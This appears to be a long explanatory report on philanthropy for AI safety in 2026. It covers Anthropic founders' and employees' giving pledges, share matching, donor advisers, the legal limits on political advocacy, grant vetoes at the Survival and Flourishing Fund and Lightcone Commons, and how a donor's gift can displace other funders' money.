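Forum posts discuss timing in more detail. Suppose a charity expects $500,000 this year and $5 million next year, once newly rich donors arrive. A gift of $100,000 would increase this year's budget by 20% or next year's by 2%. If every doubling of the budget does equal good, the gift does about nine times as much good this year. Kaufman makes this argument in his post and said he would probably follow it in his own giving. The advantage disappears if the new donors never arrive or prefer other charities.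 It shrinks if the charity can't use extra money this year and saves it instead.

Personal introductions are the hardest channel to study because they leave no public record, but they may matter most for the largest gifts. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. Joe Carlsmith, who led Open Philanthropy's research into the beliefs behind its AI grants, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Neither took a job advising donors, but a colleague with shares to give away can ask them about a charity, and their advice may influence that colleague more than a long public guide.

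### Pledged, set aside and granted

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge was worth about $21 billion in January 2026, based on the estimate of $3.7 billion per founder in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). Transformer put it at about $38 billion in March, and it was worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November. This more than fivefold increase in ten months did not require any founder to give anything, and the pledge's value could fall just as easily.

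The founders also haven't said how much of this is for alignment. When Amodei discussed the pledge in January, he was writing about inequality and warned of a concentration of wealth "that will break society". According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder will soon donate to a government savings programme for children. Advocates for alignment therefore have to persuade even donors who work on AI safety to fund it.

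Anthropic employees have had few chances to sell their shares. In February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, but buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. Anthropic (2026) priced its listing at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion, by the time it closed on 20 November. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of that, and the rest were new shares whose proceeds went to the company. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press, so even those who have already chosen a charity may have to wait.

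When employees do give shares, Anthropic matches the gift with a special class of share. Early hires could get three dollars from the company for each dollar they gave, and about half of all employees take part in some form of matching. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the matching shares, called Class N, carry almost no voting rights but generally become ordinary shares when their holder sells them to an outsider. A charity can therefore sell them without first gaining a say in how Anthropic is run. Other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share makes theirs a smaller part of the company.

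The match increases the amount of money an advocate can influence by persuading one early employee. Suppose an employee pledges to give away $5 million in shares and puts $2 million of them into a donor-advised fund, perhaps at Daffy, one of the providers that work with Anthropic. If she qualifies for the three-to-one match and it goes into the same account, she has $8 million to recommend for grants. She then recommends $500,000 for an alignment group. A journalist could accurately report the $5 million pledge, the $8 million balance or the $500,000 grant, but only the grant would pay researchers' salaries.

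| Stage | What is known for Anthropic's founders and staff | Who can still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $112 billion from the co-founders at the listing price; no total for staff | The donor, who can also break the pledge |
| In a charitable account | Many staff have used the match, but there is no public total | The donor recommends and the account's charity decides |
| Granted | No public total | The recipient, within any conditions on the grant |

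Money can stay in a donor-advised fund for a long time. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but American law sets no such minimum for an individual donor-advised fund. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* expresses doubt that donors will honour their pledges and that the money will leave these accounts quickly. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, expects employees of AI companies to give faster than earlier generations did because they can already see AI's effects. He may be right, but he has a financial interest in the matter because Daffy sells these accounts.

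Separately, Anthropic proposed in October putting 5% of its own shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline. Alignment charities can't count on this money, because Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety and interpretability research inside the company, and the example it gave for the fund was helping workers whom AI disrupts. Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would run the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

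Anthropic also said that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. That would be about $300 billion at the listing valuation. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledge leaves a little over $110 billion, which presumably comes from employees' pledges and the company's matches. If so, the staff as a group matter about as much as the seven founders, and advocates have thousands of people to persuade.

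### Who wants to advise them

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, named Coefficient, Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project as well placed to advise Anthropic's donors. Astralis may not belong on that list, because under its gift policy it doesn't accept money from employees of major AI companies. Coefficient has the most staff and the longest record, but Alexander Berger said in July that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" and that there was plenty of room for other organisations. Lightcone Commons is also courting these donors, and anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can join.

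Private banks want the same clients for other reasons. *Charitable giving after Buffett* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the listing is creating hundreds of people worth at least $100 million each. Wealth planners from firms such as Northern Trust and BNY Wealth are urging them to make sure they have enough cash before they plan a legacy. This advice is sensible for someone whose whole fortune is in one volatile stock. But wealth managers often charge a percentage of the money they manage, so a client who soon gives half of it away may reduce their fees.

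Advocates for other causes also try to guide these donors. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing inspired many effective altruists, calls the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* is part of a series of proposals for these donors, one of which argues that the world could effectively spend $50 billion a year. Melissa Stevens, who runs the Milken Institute's philanthropy practice, advises the newly rich as well (Stevens 2026, *In nearly 2 decades of leading philanthropy at the Milken Institute*). Alignment has an advantage with donors who already worry about AI, but global health charities can show them much clearer results.

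There may be too many would-be advisers. Chen often meets students who have read about the coming money and want to help allocate it. He tells them to start organisations instead, because he expects good projects to be scarcer than people who want to direct money. Chen has an interest in giving this advice, since he runs an incubator that needs founders, but his point fits what Coefficient has found when looking for projects in neglected areas.

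### Relying on people you trust

A donor with this many advisers has to choose among them, and the easiest way is to ask people she already knows. Habryka thinks that newly rich people who consider starting a foundation soon wonder whom they would trust with most of their net worth. A stranger might waste the money or take 5% of it, so they often set up a family office, a private firm that manages one family's money, and put someone they have known for years in charge.

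This option is better for Anthropic's staff than for most rich people. Karnofsky has written that many of them are socially part of the AI safety community. Someone who worked beside a researcher for three years knows whether he finishes projects and admits mistakes, which a grantmaker would struggle to learn from a few calls to references. If they became friends before the donor was rich, the researcher had no reason to try to impress her to get funding.

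Many of these donors also understand the work. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford and a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. That is a good reason to let an interpretability researcher fund interpretability, but a weaker reason to trust her friends' views on Chinese AI policy, which she and her friends may know little about.

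Trusted friends also tend to share opinions. Suppose a donor asks five people whether to fund a project and follows the majority, and each person has a 70% chance of being right. If they judge independently, she'll be right about 84% of the time. If all five got their opinion from the same blog post, she'll be right only 70% of the time, and their agreement will make her more confident than she should be. Real networks fall somewhere in between. Transformer warns of this kind of groupthink because many of the nonprofits that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share the outlook of Anthropic's staff. Coefficient has asked other funders to correct its "blind spots", but donors who copy Coefficient's choices can't do that.

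Some critics object to effective altruism itself. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) criticises the listing for putting great wealth in the hands of people with more or less open sympathies for the movement. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from it, and nobody has published a survey of what the wider staff believe. Donors may also avoid charities that criticise their employer, which would bias their choices whatever they thought of effective altruism.

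Flattery also damages donors' trust in the people around them. Mowshowitz expects wise donors to fear that they will lose normal friendships and honest conversation as soon as they start giving money away. Once people know that a colleague has $10 million to donate, a friend with a project has a reason to agree with her, and she can no longer tell whether he means it. Her old friendships are still useful evidence of what people were like before, but they help less with a founder she met last month. Many of the projects that need money will come from people she doesn't know yet.

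### How new donors go wrong

Mowshowitz and Habryka give the fullest account of what happens to rich donors without better help. Mowshowitz predicts that new donors will put a lot of money into safe choices that are easy to explain, or give it to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes. Some will let people with other interests control their decisions, or will be taken in by people who set out to exploit them. Mowshowitz also expects new donors to miss strange and small projects, fail to coordinate with other funders, and often leave much of the money unspent for years. Habryka adds that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves, and that the best evaluators don't want to spend their careers working for one donor.

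Their remedy is Lightcone Commons, and both have a financial stake in it. If a donor gave $10 million on Mowshowitz's recommendation and paid the full fee, Habryka's platform would receive $300,000 and Mowshowitz would receive $200,000. Habryka has helped distribute more than $150 million in grants, so he has a lot of firsthand experience with philanthropy. But he gives no count of failures to support his claim that the vast majority of philanthropists fail, and other people who sell advice could make the same claim.

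Habryka also criticizes his competitors. He told Chen that GiveWell earned trust by showing its reasoning, that Coefficient has largely given this up, and that Longview never really tried it and relies on close relationships with its donors. He suspects that many effective altruists praise Longview because they fear the money would otherwise never reach charity. He gave no evidence for this, and was planning his own platform at the time. His point about Coefficient is easier to check. Coefficient says it publishes less than it used to, and Karnofsky and Carlsmith, the two writers Habryka misses, have both left for Anthropic. Published reasoning can partly substitute for trust because a donor can test it without knowing the writer.

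The prediction about delay has the best independent support. David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little or nothing in the early years because they are busy and have too many options. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many of them signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth, but critics say most signers have yet to follow through. Moskovitz is an exception, since he and Cari Tuna set up Good Ventures around the time Facebook went public.

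Some donors delay because they can't decide where to give, and advocates may be able to help them with a guide or an introduction. Advocates probably can't help when donors delay because their values have changed or they have got used to being rich. Callahan and Wenar both expect Anthropic's donors to keep their promises eventually, but neither says when.

A shortage of places to give could also slow donors down. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that the money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. *the third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* replies that American giving grew by $30 billion in the past year, so finding somewhere to spend another $50 billion won't be hard. This is probably true of philanthropy as a whole, since hospitals and universities can always take more. But alignment is a much smaller field, and a donor who insists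 on excellent projects could easily run out of them.

Restrictions on their shares prevent most Anthropic employees from giving until spring. Those who use the winter to choose a fund, or to get to know a few researchers' work, could give within days of the restrictions ending and avoid having to choose while charities and advisers across the field are trying to reach them.

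## Grants to advocacy groups, and who may block them

An Anthropic employee who puts her shares into a donor-advised fund can later recommend that the money go to alignment research, but she can't use it to help elect a member of Congress who wants to regulate AI. American law sets different limits for each kind of organisation that handles political money, so donors who want to change policy often have to give part of their money another way. Funders also disagree more about advocacy than about most research, and in 2026 they argued openly over who may stop a grant.

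### What each kind of organisation may spend

The tax code defines lobbying as trying to influence specific legislation, either by contacting lawmakers and their staff or by urging the public to do so. A charity that campaigns to pass a particular bill is lobbying, but one that publishes a balanced study of AI risks or asks a government agency to tighten a rule is not.

| Organisation | Lobbying | Elections | Tax deduction for the donor |
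|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Effectively none | None | Yes |
| Public charity | Limited | None | Yes |
| Social-welfare organisation | No limit, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity | No |
| Political action committee (PAC) | Little, because its tax exemption covers election work | Its main activity | No |

Under section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation that spends money on lobbying, or earmarks a grant for it, owes a tax of 20% of the amount. The foundation can still support a charity that lobbies, either by giving money for general use or by funding the parts of a project that don't involve lobbying. If a charity budgets $400,000 for a project on AI liability, including $60,000 for lobbying, a foundation can safely give up to $340,000 to the project.

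Public charities can lobby within limits. Those that choose the formula in section 501(h) can spend 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can spend $250,000 on lobbying, of which at most a quarter ($62,500) can go to urging the public to contact lawmakers. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling when it spends $17 million a year, so one that spends $50 million can use only 2% of it for lobbying.

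A social-welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit and can also support candidates. It usually doesn't have to name its donors publicly. PACs must, and they come in two main kinds. An ordinary PAC can take up to $5,000 a year from each person and give money to candidates. A super PAC can take unlimited amounts but has to spend the money independently of candidates. Companies without federal contracts can also give to super PACs. For the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and the same again for the general election.

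Suppose the software engineer from the first section had kept her $100,000 instead of paying it into a donor-advised fund. She could have given $7,000 to a candidate and $93,000 to a social-welfare organisation, but she would have lost a tax deduction worth perhaps $30,000. With that deduction, a $100,000 charitable gift would have cost her about $70,000, so the political money would have to do about 43% more good per dollar to be the better choice.

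### Public First Action and the candidates

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a social-welfare organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group can't use them to influence any federal, state or local election. The group does back some candidates, and the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the first gift was for them.

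A restriction like this controls how the group spends Anthropic's money, but has less control over how it spends its money overall. Imagine an organisation with $10 million of unrestricted donations that plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If it receives another $20 million for education only, it can pay for all its education work from the new gift and move the $5 million it had set aside for education to elections. Its election budget doubles to $10 million, although none of the restricted money goes there. Whether this happened at Public First Action depends on what its other donors gave and what it had planned to spend.

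Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter regulation and planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Anthropic's $40 million is about a third of that, but the sums aren't directly comparable because Leading the Future can spend its money on elections.

Anthropic's employees have also given to candidates personally. According to Transformer, by March 2026 they had donated $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians who favour AI safety rules: Alex Bores of New York, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. If it all went directly to the four candidates, at least 15 people must have contributed, since each person could give them at most $28,000 in total. This is far less than the company's own gifts, but it comes without the company's restriction.

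One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than his income that year, to the candidates Bores and Wiener and to other AI safety work in American politics. Campaign contribution limits would have allowed him to give the two candidates only a combined $14,000. A donor who wants to give more has to find other candidates or groups, and so needs advice much as a donor to research does.

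Some of that advice comes from general donor advisors such as Coefficient and the Effective Institutions Project. The latter depends on grants itself, and SFF recommended about $2.2 million for it in 2026. A few people specialise in political giving. Eric Neyman, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, now looks for promising opportunities in policy and advocacy. The launch post for Lightcone Commons lists him among the evaluators Oliver Habryka would like to recruit.

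A rich donor can also build an advocacy group without going through advisors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, did this with his brother Gabriel, who started Guarding Against Pandemics. According to Fortune (2023), the group raised more than $22 million in 2021, its first year, mostly from Sam. A lawsuit over FTX's collapse later alleged that Sam had directed at least $35 million to the group, mostly from accounts that mixed customers' money with other funds.

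### The unilateralist's curse

Bankman-Fried could create a major group to lobby for better protection against pandemics within a year without convincing any other funder that it was a good idea, though the lobbying may well have been worthwhile. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each do something alone, whether it happens depends on whoever is most optimistic about it, even if they all mean well.

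Suppose five funders consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly funding it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five turn it down is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the project has a 41% chance of being funded.

Advocacy is particularly exposed to this problem because one group's mistake may harm other groups. A failed interpretability project mostly wastes its own budget, but a campaign that exaggerates the evidence or threatens lawmakers could make them less willing to meet anyone who works on AI safety.

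Requiring more than one funder to agree would help, but it also stops good projects. The table adds a good project that each funder, again independently, has a 60% chance of approving.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project gets funded | Good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 99% |
| Two of five | 8% | 91% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 68% |
| All five | 0.001% | 8% |

Requiring all five funders to agree gives each of them a veto and blocks nearly everything. The best rule depends on how much harm a bad project does. In an example with 100 proposals, 90 would each do one unit of good and 10 would do harm. If each harmful project does one unit of harm, the funders do best by letting any one of them act alone. If it does five units, requiring two approvals is better, with a net gain of about 78 units compared with 69 when any funder can act alone. At 50 units, requiring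 three approvals is best, and letting funders act alone would do more harm than good.

However, funders in a small field rarely judge independently. If all five always reached the same verdict, the harmful project would get funded only 10% of the time, and a veto would add no protection. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would get funded about 25% of the time. Shared opinions also make extra funders less useful to good projects. If all five always agreed, the good project would go unfunded 40% of the time.

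A funder can reduce the curse without giving anyone a veto by asking what the others decided. With the same 90 good and 10 harmful proposals, a funder who likes a project and knows nothing about the others' views should put the chance that it is harmful at 2%. If she learns that the other four examined it and rejected it, that chance rises to 32%. She might still fund it if the possible harm were small. But the others may have refused because they had run out of money or never read the application, and then she learns much less from their refusals.

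### SFC's right to refuse

SFF's rounds are vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse because one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded, and the others have no veto.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that SFC, the company that runs the rounds, takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make. SFC therefore claims the right to object to a proposed grant and decline to "facilitate" it, most likely when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. This right covers only SFC's own work, so a funder who disagreed could presumably still pay the group directly, outside SFC's process.

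SFC asked outside organisations for advice on the disputed cases. It invited groups it had previously worked with or recommended for funding, and nine agreed. They reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and could give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. SFC then decided which grants to facilitate.

SFC's early messages told Evaluators and Speculators, the people who approve SFF's early grants, that the panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. SFC has since said that the panel never had any decision-making power and that the messages reflected confusion inside the company about the panel's purpose. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake.

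The correction clarified the panel's role but left SFC with the power to decline applications. In a 9 September update quoted by Manifund, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also confirmed that SFC had declined to facilitate some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

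Few funders would object to the rule on violence. The rule on public debate is much harder to apply, because almost any effective campaign angers somebody, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which warnings are inflammatory. Jaan Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. Most of these would need new laws, which are unlikely to pass without advocacy.

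*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator in July, complained of "confusing policies" on who could apply, some of them meant to avoid funding a large share of advocacy projects. The evaluator thought these policies wasted time, left various groups uncertain and might cause SFF to miss good grants. Another evaluator from the same round wrote that SFF had suggested waiting to publish about their biggest concern, which they didn't name, until SFF had a final policy in September.

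The choice of advisers is also open to criticism. Four of the nine have agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommended grants for 2026 include $1,039,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, $875,000 for FAR AI and $492,000 for the Center for AI Safety, counting matching pledges. Andrew Critch, one of SFC's two board members, has a part-time appointment at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

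SFC wanted opinions from organisations active in the same area as the disputed grants. In a field this small, those organisations are likely to be friends of the applicant or competitors for the same money. None of this shows that any adviser marked down a rival. But five of the nine advisers are anonymous to the public, and only SFC staff and the funders see each organisation's opinions. Evaluators and Speculators typically see just the number of positive and negative opinions. The secrecy lets advisers be frank about their peers, but it also makes biased opinions hard to notice and mistaken ones hard to answer.

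SFF's published list omits any grants that SFC stopped, so outsiders can't tell whether those projects were harmful or useful. The list does show that SFC allowed some grants to protest groups. PauseAI Global, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, was among the larger recipients, with $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Its German branch got $38,000.

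SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic, because more grants would then carry serious risks. It also plans to invite different organisations over time. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many recommended grants it declined each year and the general reasons, without identifying the applicants or the advisers.

### The withdrawn grant to John Wentworth

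SFF announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. In a statement quoted by Manifund, SFF said it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended amount. He no longer appears in the published list.

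This case differs from SFC's refusals in two ways. The funders themselves decided not to pay, and nobody disputes that donors may change their minds before giving their own money. SFF also cited Wentworth's public statements as the reason, not a fault in his research. A funder might reasonably refuse to be associated with someone whose statements it finds disturbing, however good their work is. But a grantee who has seen a recommendation withdrawn after it was announced has reason to wait for the money before hiring anyone, and perhaps to be more careful about what they say in public.

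### No vetoes at Lightcone Commons

Habryka designed Lightcone Commons so that no funder or evaluator can block another's grant, which means a single funder can support a project that everyone else thinks is harmful. Under SFC's rules, by contrast, SFC could decline to help a project even if a majority of funders and evaluators supported it. Habryka wants people with very different worldviews to use Lightcone Commons, criticise each other's plans and share the cost of whatever they agree on.

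Lightcone can also pass money to groups that aren't charities. Its nonprofit handles charitable donations, and a separate company signs contracts with other recipients, which can include social-welfare organisations. Funders can set their own restrictions for ethical, legal or tax reasons. Lightcone itself can also decline to process a payment, as SFC can.

Funders who object to a grant have some informal power. A round ends only when every funder approves, so one who feels strongly could threaten to leave and take their money. The others might drop the disputed project to keep a large funder, and Habryka would be reluctant to remove a funder who was providing a quarter of the money.

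Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both SFF and Lightcone, so a group that SFC turned away could apply to Lightcone and reach the same two donors through different evaluators. SFC's refusal protects SFF from being responsible for a grant, but it can't do much to stop a project from finding money elsewhere. If a project is dangerous, SFC would do more good by explaining its concerns to other funders than by quietly declining to process the payment.

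### PauseAI US and Coefficient

A large funder's refusal can have nearly the same effect as a veto. Coefficient is expected to provide more than half of the field's money in 2026, so a group it won't support has to rely on the rest. Transformer reported in March that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, had publicly accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Most of the money Coefficient gives away comes from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient, published a statement from Coefficient about its work with other donors, but no reply to Elmore's accusation.

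The law alone wouldn't explain a refusal, since a private foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies within legal limits. But a funder's staff could turn down PauseAI US for ordinary reasons. They might doubt that protests change policy, worry that protests would hinder the policy groups Coefficient already supports, or think a pause is the wrong goal. A refusal by itself is therefore weak evidence of the motive Elmore alleges.

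SFF's 2026 grants count somewhat against her explanation, at least for Moskovitz. He provided $480,000 for PauseAI Global, a separate organisation with much the same aim, and he could have declined, as he and Tallinn did with Wentworth. This doesn't settle what Coefficient's own staff think, because other people chose the grants in SFF's round. PauseAI US isn't on SFF's 2026 list, but it may not have applied.

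## What a donor's money adds when other funders respond

If Coefficient won't fund PauseAI US, a donor who gives the group $10,000 can be fairly sure the gift will increase its budget by $10,000. But if Coefficient funds a group in full, it may respond to a $10,000 donation by giving that group $10,000 less. This is funding displacement, which insiders call "funging". When this happens, the donor has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient does with the money it saved.

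### Working out what a gift adds

The value of a gift then depends on three numbers. Let v be the good a dollar does at the project, f the share of the gift that displaces another funder's money, and w the good a dollar does in that funder's next use. Each dollar the donor gives adds

(1 − f) · v + f · w.

Suppose v is 10 for a popular project, and 80% of a gift to it displaces another funder's money, which then goes to a use worth 4. Each dollar of the gift adds 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. A weaker project worth 7 that nobody else will fund adds the full 7, so the donor should choose it. The popular project would be the better choice only if less than half of the gift displaced other funding.

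The answer also depends on w, the value of the displaced funder's next use of the money. If w is 8 instead of 4, the gift to the popular project adds 8.4, which is more than a gift to the neglected project adds. A donor who thinks the other funder chooses better than she does might even welcome displacement.

Donors usually know least about w, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the money Good Ventures saves stays in its AI budget. Good Ventures could spend it on another alignment group, spend it on a different cause, or keep it for later. Reid (2026) writes in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, and are giving faster because they expect many more funders in the coming years. If savings on an AI grant ended up buying malaria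 nets, a donor who cares only about alignment would set w at zero, while one who cares about both causes might set it quite high.

A donor can learn more about f by asking the group and its largest funder what each would do without her gift. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of SFF's 2026 evaluators writes that Good Ventures is often happy for flexible donors to skip the groups it fully funds and fund good projects that it won't. The evaluator also thought colleagues gave too little attention to displacement and to how long each applicant could survive on its existing money. Survival time affects displacement because a group with two years of cash gives its other funders time to notice a new gift and reduce their own, while a group about to close needs the money before they can adjust.

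### Are outside donors' dollars worth two to five times as much?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically recommend AI safety grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding here means the weakest grants Good Ventures still makes, not its average grant. If those grants do 4 units of good per dollar, the recommended ones would typically do 8 to 20.

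Its first reason was that Good Ventures turns down some work that Coefficient considers outstanding. Coefficient's example was conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy, though what Good Ventures turns down has changed over time. Other gaps exist because foundations can't pay for election campaigns, and because many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear to be under an American funder's influence. Around the time of SFF's 2024 round, Coefficient also judged most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, to be below its funding bar. That gap is an opportunity only for a donor who thinks Coefficient misjudged the work.

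An evaluator in that 2024 round guessed that groups without access to Good Ventures could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and estimated that these groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. This supports the direction of Coefficient's claim but suggests a smaller multiple.

Coefficient's second reason was that some groups need a mixture of funders. A right-of-centre group has more influence if some of its money visibly comes from the right, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want to limit Good Ventures' share of their income. If a group at its limit won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept one more from them. In the formula, f becomes −1 and the gift adds 2v − w. With v at 10 and w at 4, that is 16, or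 four times the value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar. Even with v at 6, the gift would add 8, or twice the value of that marginal dollar. This reason alone could therefore produce a figure in Coefficient's range for groups that hold to such a limit.

The other two reasons don't support the multiple. Coefficient was right that new funders could correct its blind spots, but it can't recommend opportunities it doesn't see. It also said that the whole field was short of money, since climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large. But a shortage across the field also raises the value of Good Ventures' own marginal dollar, so the ratio stays the same.

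The claim also predates the growth of 2026. Coefficient's annual AI commitments have nearly tripled, and Manifund's figures suggest that the other funders, excluding two with no figure for 2025, will go from about $157 million to about $742 million. If the marginal dollar loses half its value each time spending doubles, which is a rough assumption, Coefficient's is now worth about a third of what it was and the other funders' about a fifth. The range of 2 to 5 would then shrink to about 1.2 to 3.

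That calculation probably makes the decline look too steep. Much of the new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants for biological, cyber and model safety may do little for a conservative think tank. If we leave out the three funders that gave nothing in 2025, the others grew about as fast as Coefficient, and the range hardly changes. Groups that limit the share of their funding that comes from Good Ventures also need more outside money when Coefficient offers them larger grants. But Moskovitz's money now reaches some groups through SFF's evaluators, so a group that Coefficient's staff reject may still get some of it.

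Even if the ratio has held, each outside dollar probably does less good than it did. On the same assumption, a grant three times as good as Coefficient's marginal grant in 2026 does roughly as much per dollar as the marginal grant did in 2025. Better AI models have made some safety research more productive, which tends to increase the good each dollar does. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and says the field could soon receive that much every year. Good Ventures would then be one large funder among several, and the gaps it leaves would matter less.

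Coefficient Giving was looking for donors when it made the claim, and it published no supporting calculation. It reports that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient also gains if an outside donor pays for a group it would have funded anyway, because that frees money for its own next choice. A donor can check each recommendation by asking how much Good Ventures would give if she gave nothing. Her gift is displacing Good Ventures' money if it would give more without her, and unlocking a match if it would give less.

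The lower half of the range is still plausible for groups that Good Ventures can't or won't fully fund. There is no good reason to expect any multiple for a technical group that Coefficient already supports and would willingly give more.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Donors who understand displacement have a reason to wait for another donor to give first. Suppose Clara and David both think a $100,000 project would do 10 units of good. Each also has a second $100,000 project in mind, which they think would do 7 units of good and the other donor thinks would do none.

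| What happens | Good by Clara's lights | Good by David's lights |
|---|---|---|
| Clara pays for the shared project | 10 | 17 |
| David pays for the shared project | 17 | 10 |
| They split the cost | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Both wait, then fund their favourites | 7 | 7 |

Clara and David would each rather pay for a shared project alone than see it fail, but each does best if the other pays. Suppose they can't talk, and they split the bill if both offer. If each offers to pay 46% of the time, neither can do better by changing, and each can expect about 11.6 units. The project then gets nothing 29% of the time, even though each would rather have paid for it alone.

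Bill-splitting at Lightcone Commons is meant to produce the situation in the third row of the table, at least among funders who join and report their preferences honestly.

A funder can also announce where its funding will stop. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated what the evaluators would have done with an extra $5 million or $15 million, and published the results for other donors. It divided the first $5 million among the evaluators using Tallinn's existing curves for them. Those curves ended there, so it split the remaining $10 million in proportion to his earlier trust in each evaluator. METR would have received $220,000 more in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million more in the larger one. FAR AI would have received $250,000 more and $610,000 more, respectively.

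A donor who fills one of these gaps is unlikely to displace Tallinn's money from that round, because he had already decided not to give more. She could still displace a gift from another reader of the list. If two donors each send METR $220,000, the second gift funds something the evaluators ranked lower. SFF asked donors to report significant gifts, but the published amounts don't change as gifts come in. The list is also less reliable towards the end, where it depends on an extrapolation of Tallinn's views.

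Funders can instead agree on shares. If Clara promises to pay exactly half and no more, David knows that she won't cover his half if he waits. But if Clara keeps her promise and David never pays, a good project gets only half of what it needs. A large funder takes this risk whenever it limits its share of a group's budget.

The last remedy is a lead funder, who investigates the project, commits a fixed sum first and tells the others how much is still missing. The sum should be fixed because the others can go on waiting if they suspect that the lead will cover any shortfall. Small donors can also lead by supporting a new organisation before Coefficient has time to look at it, then introducing it to Coefficient when it needs to grow. A later grant from Coefficient is then the result the small donor hoped for, and her money helped by keeping the organisation alive until it came.

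### When a matching pledge adds money

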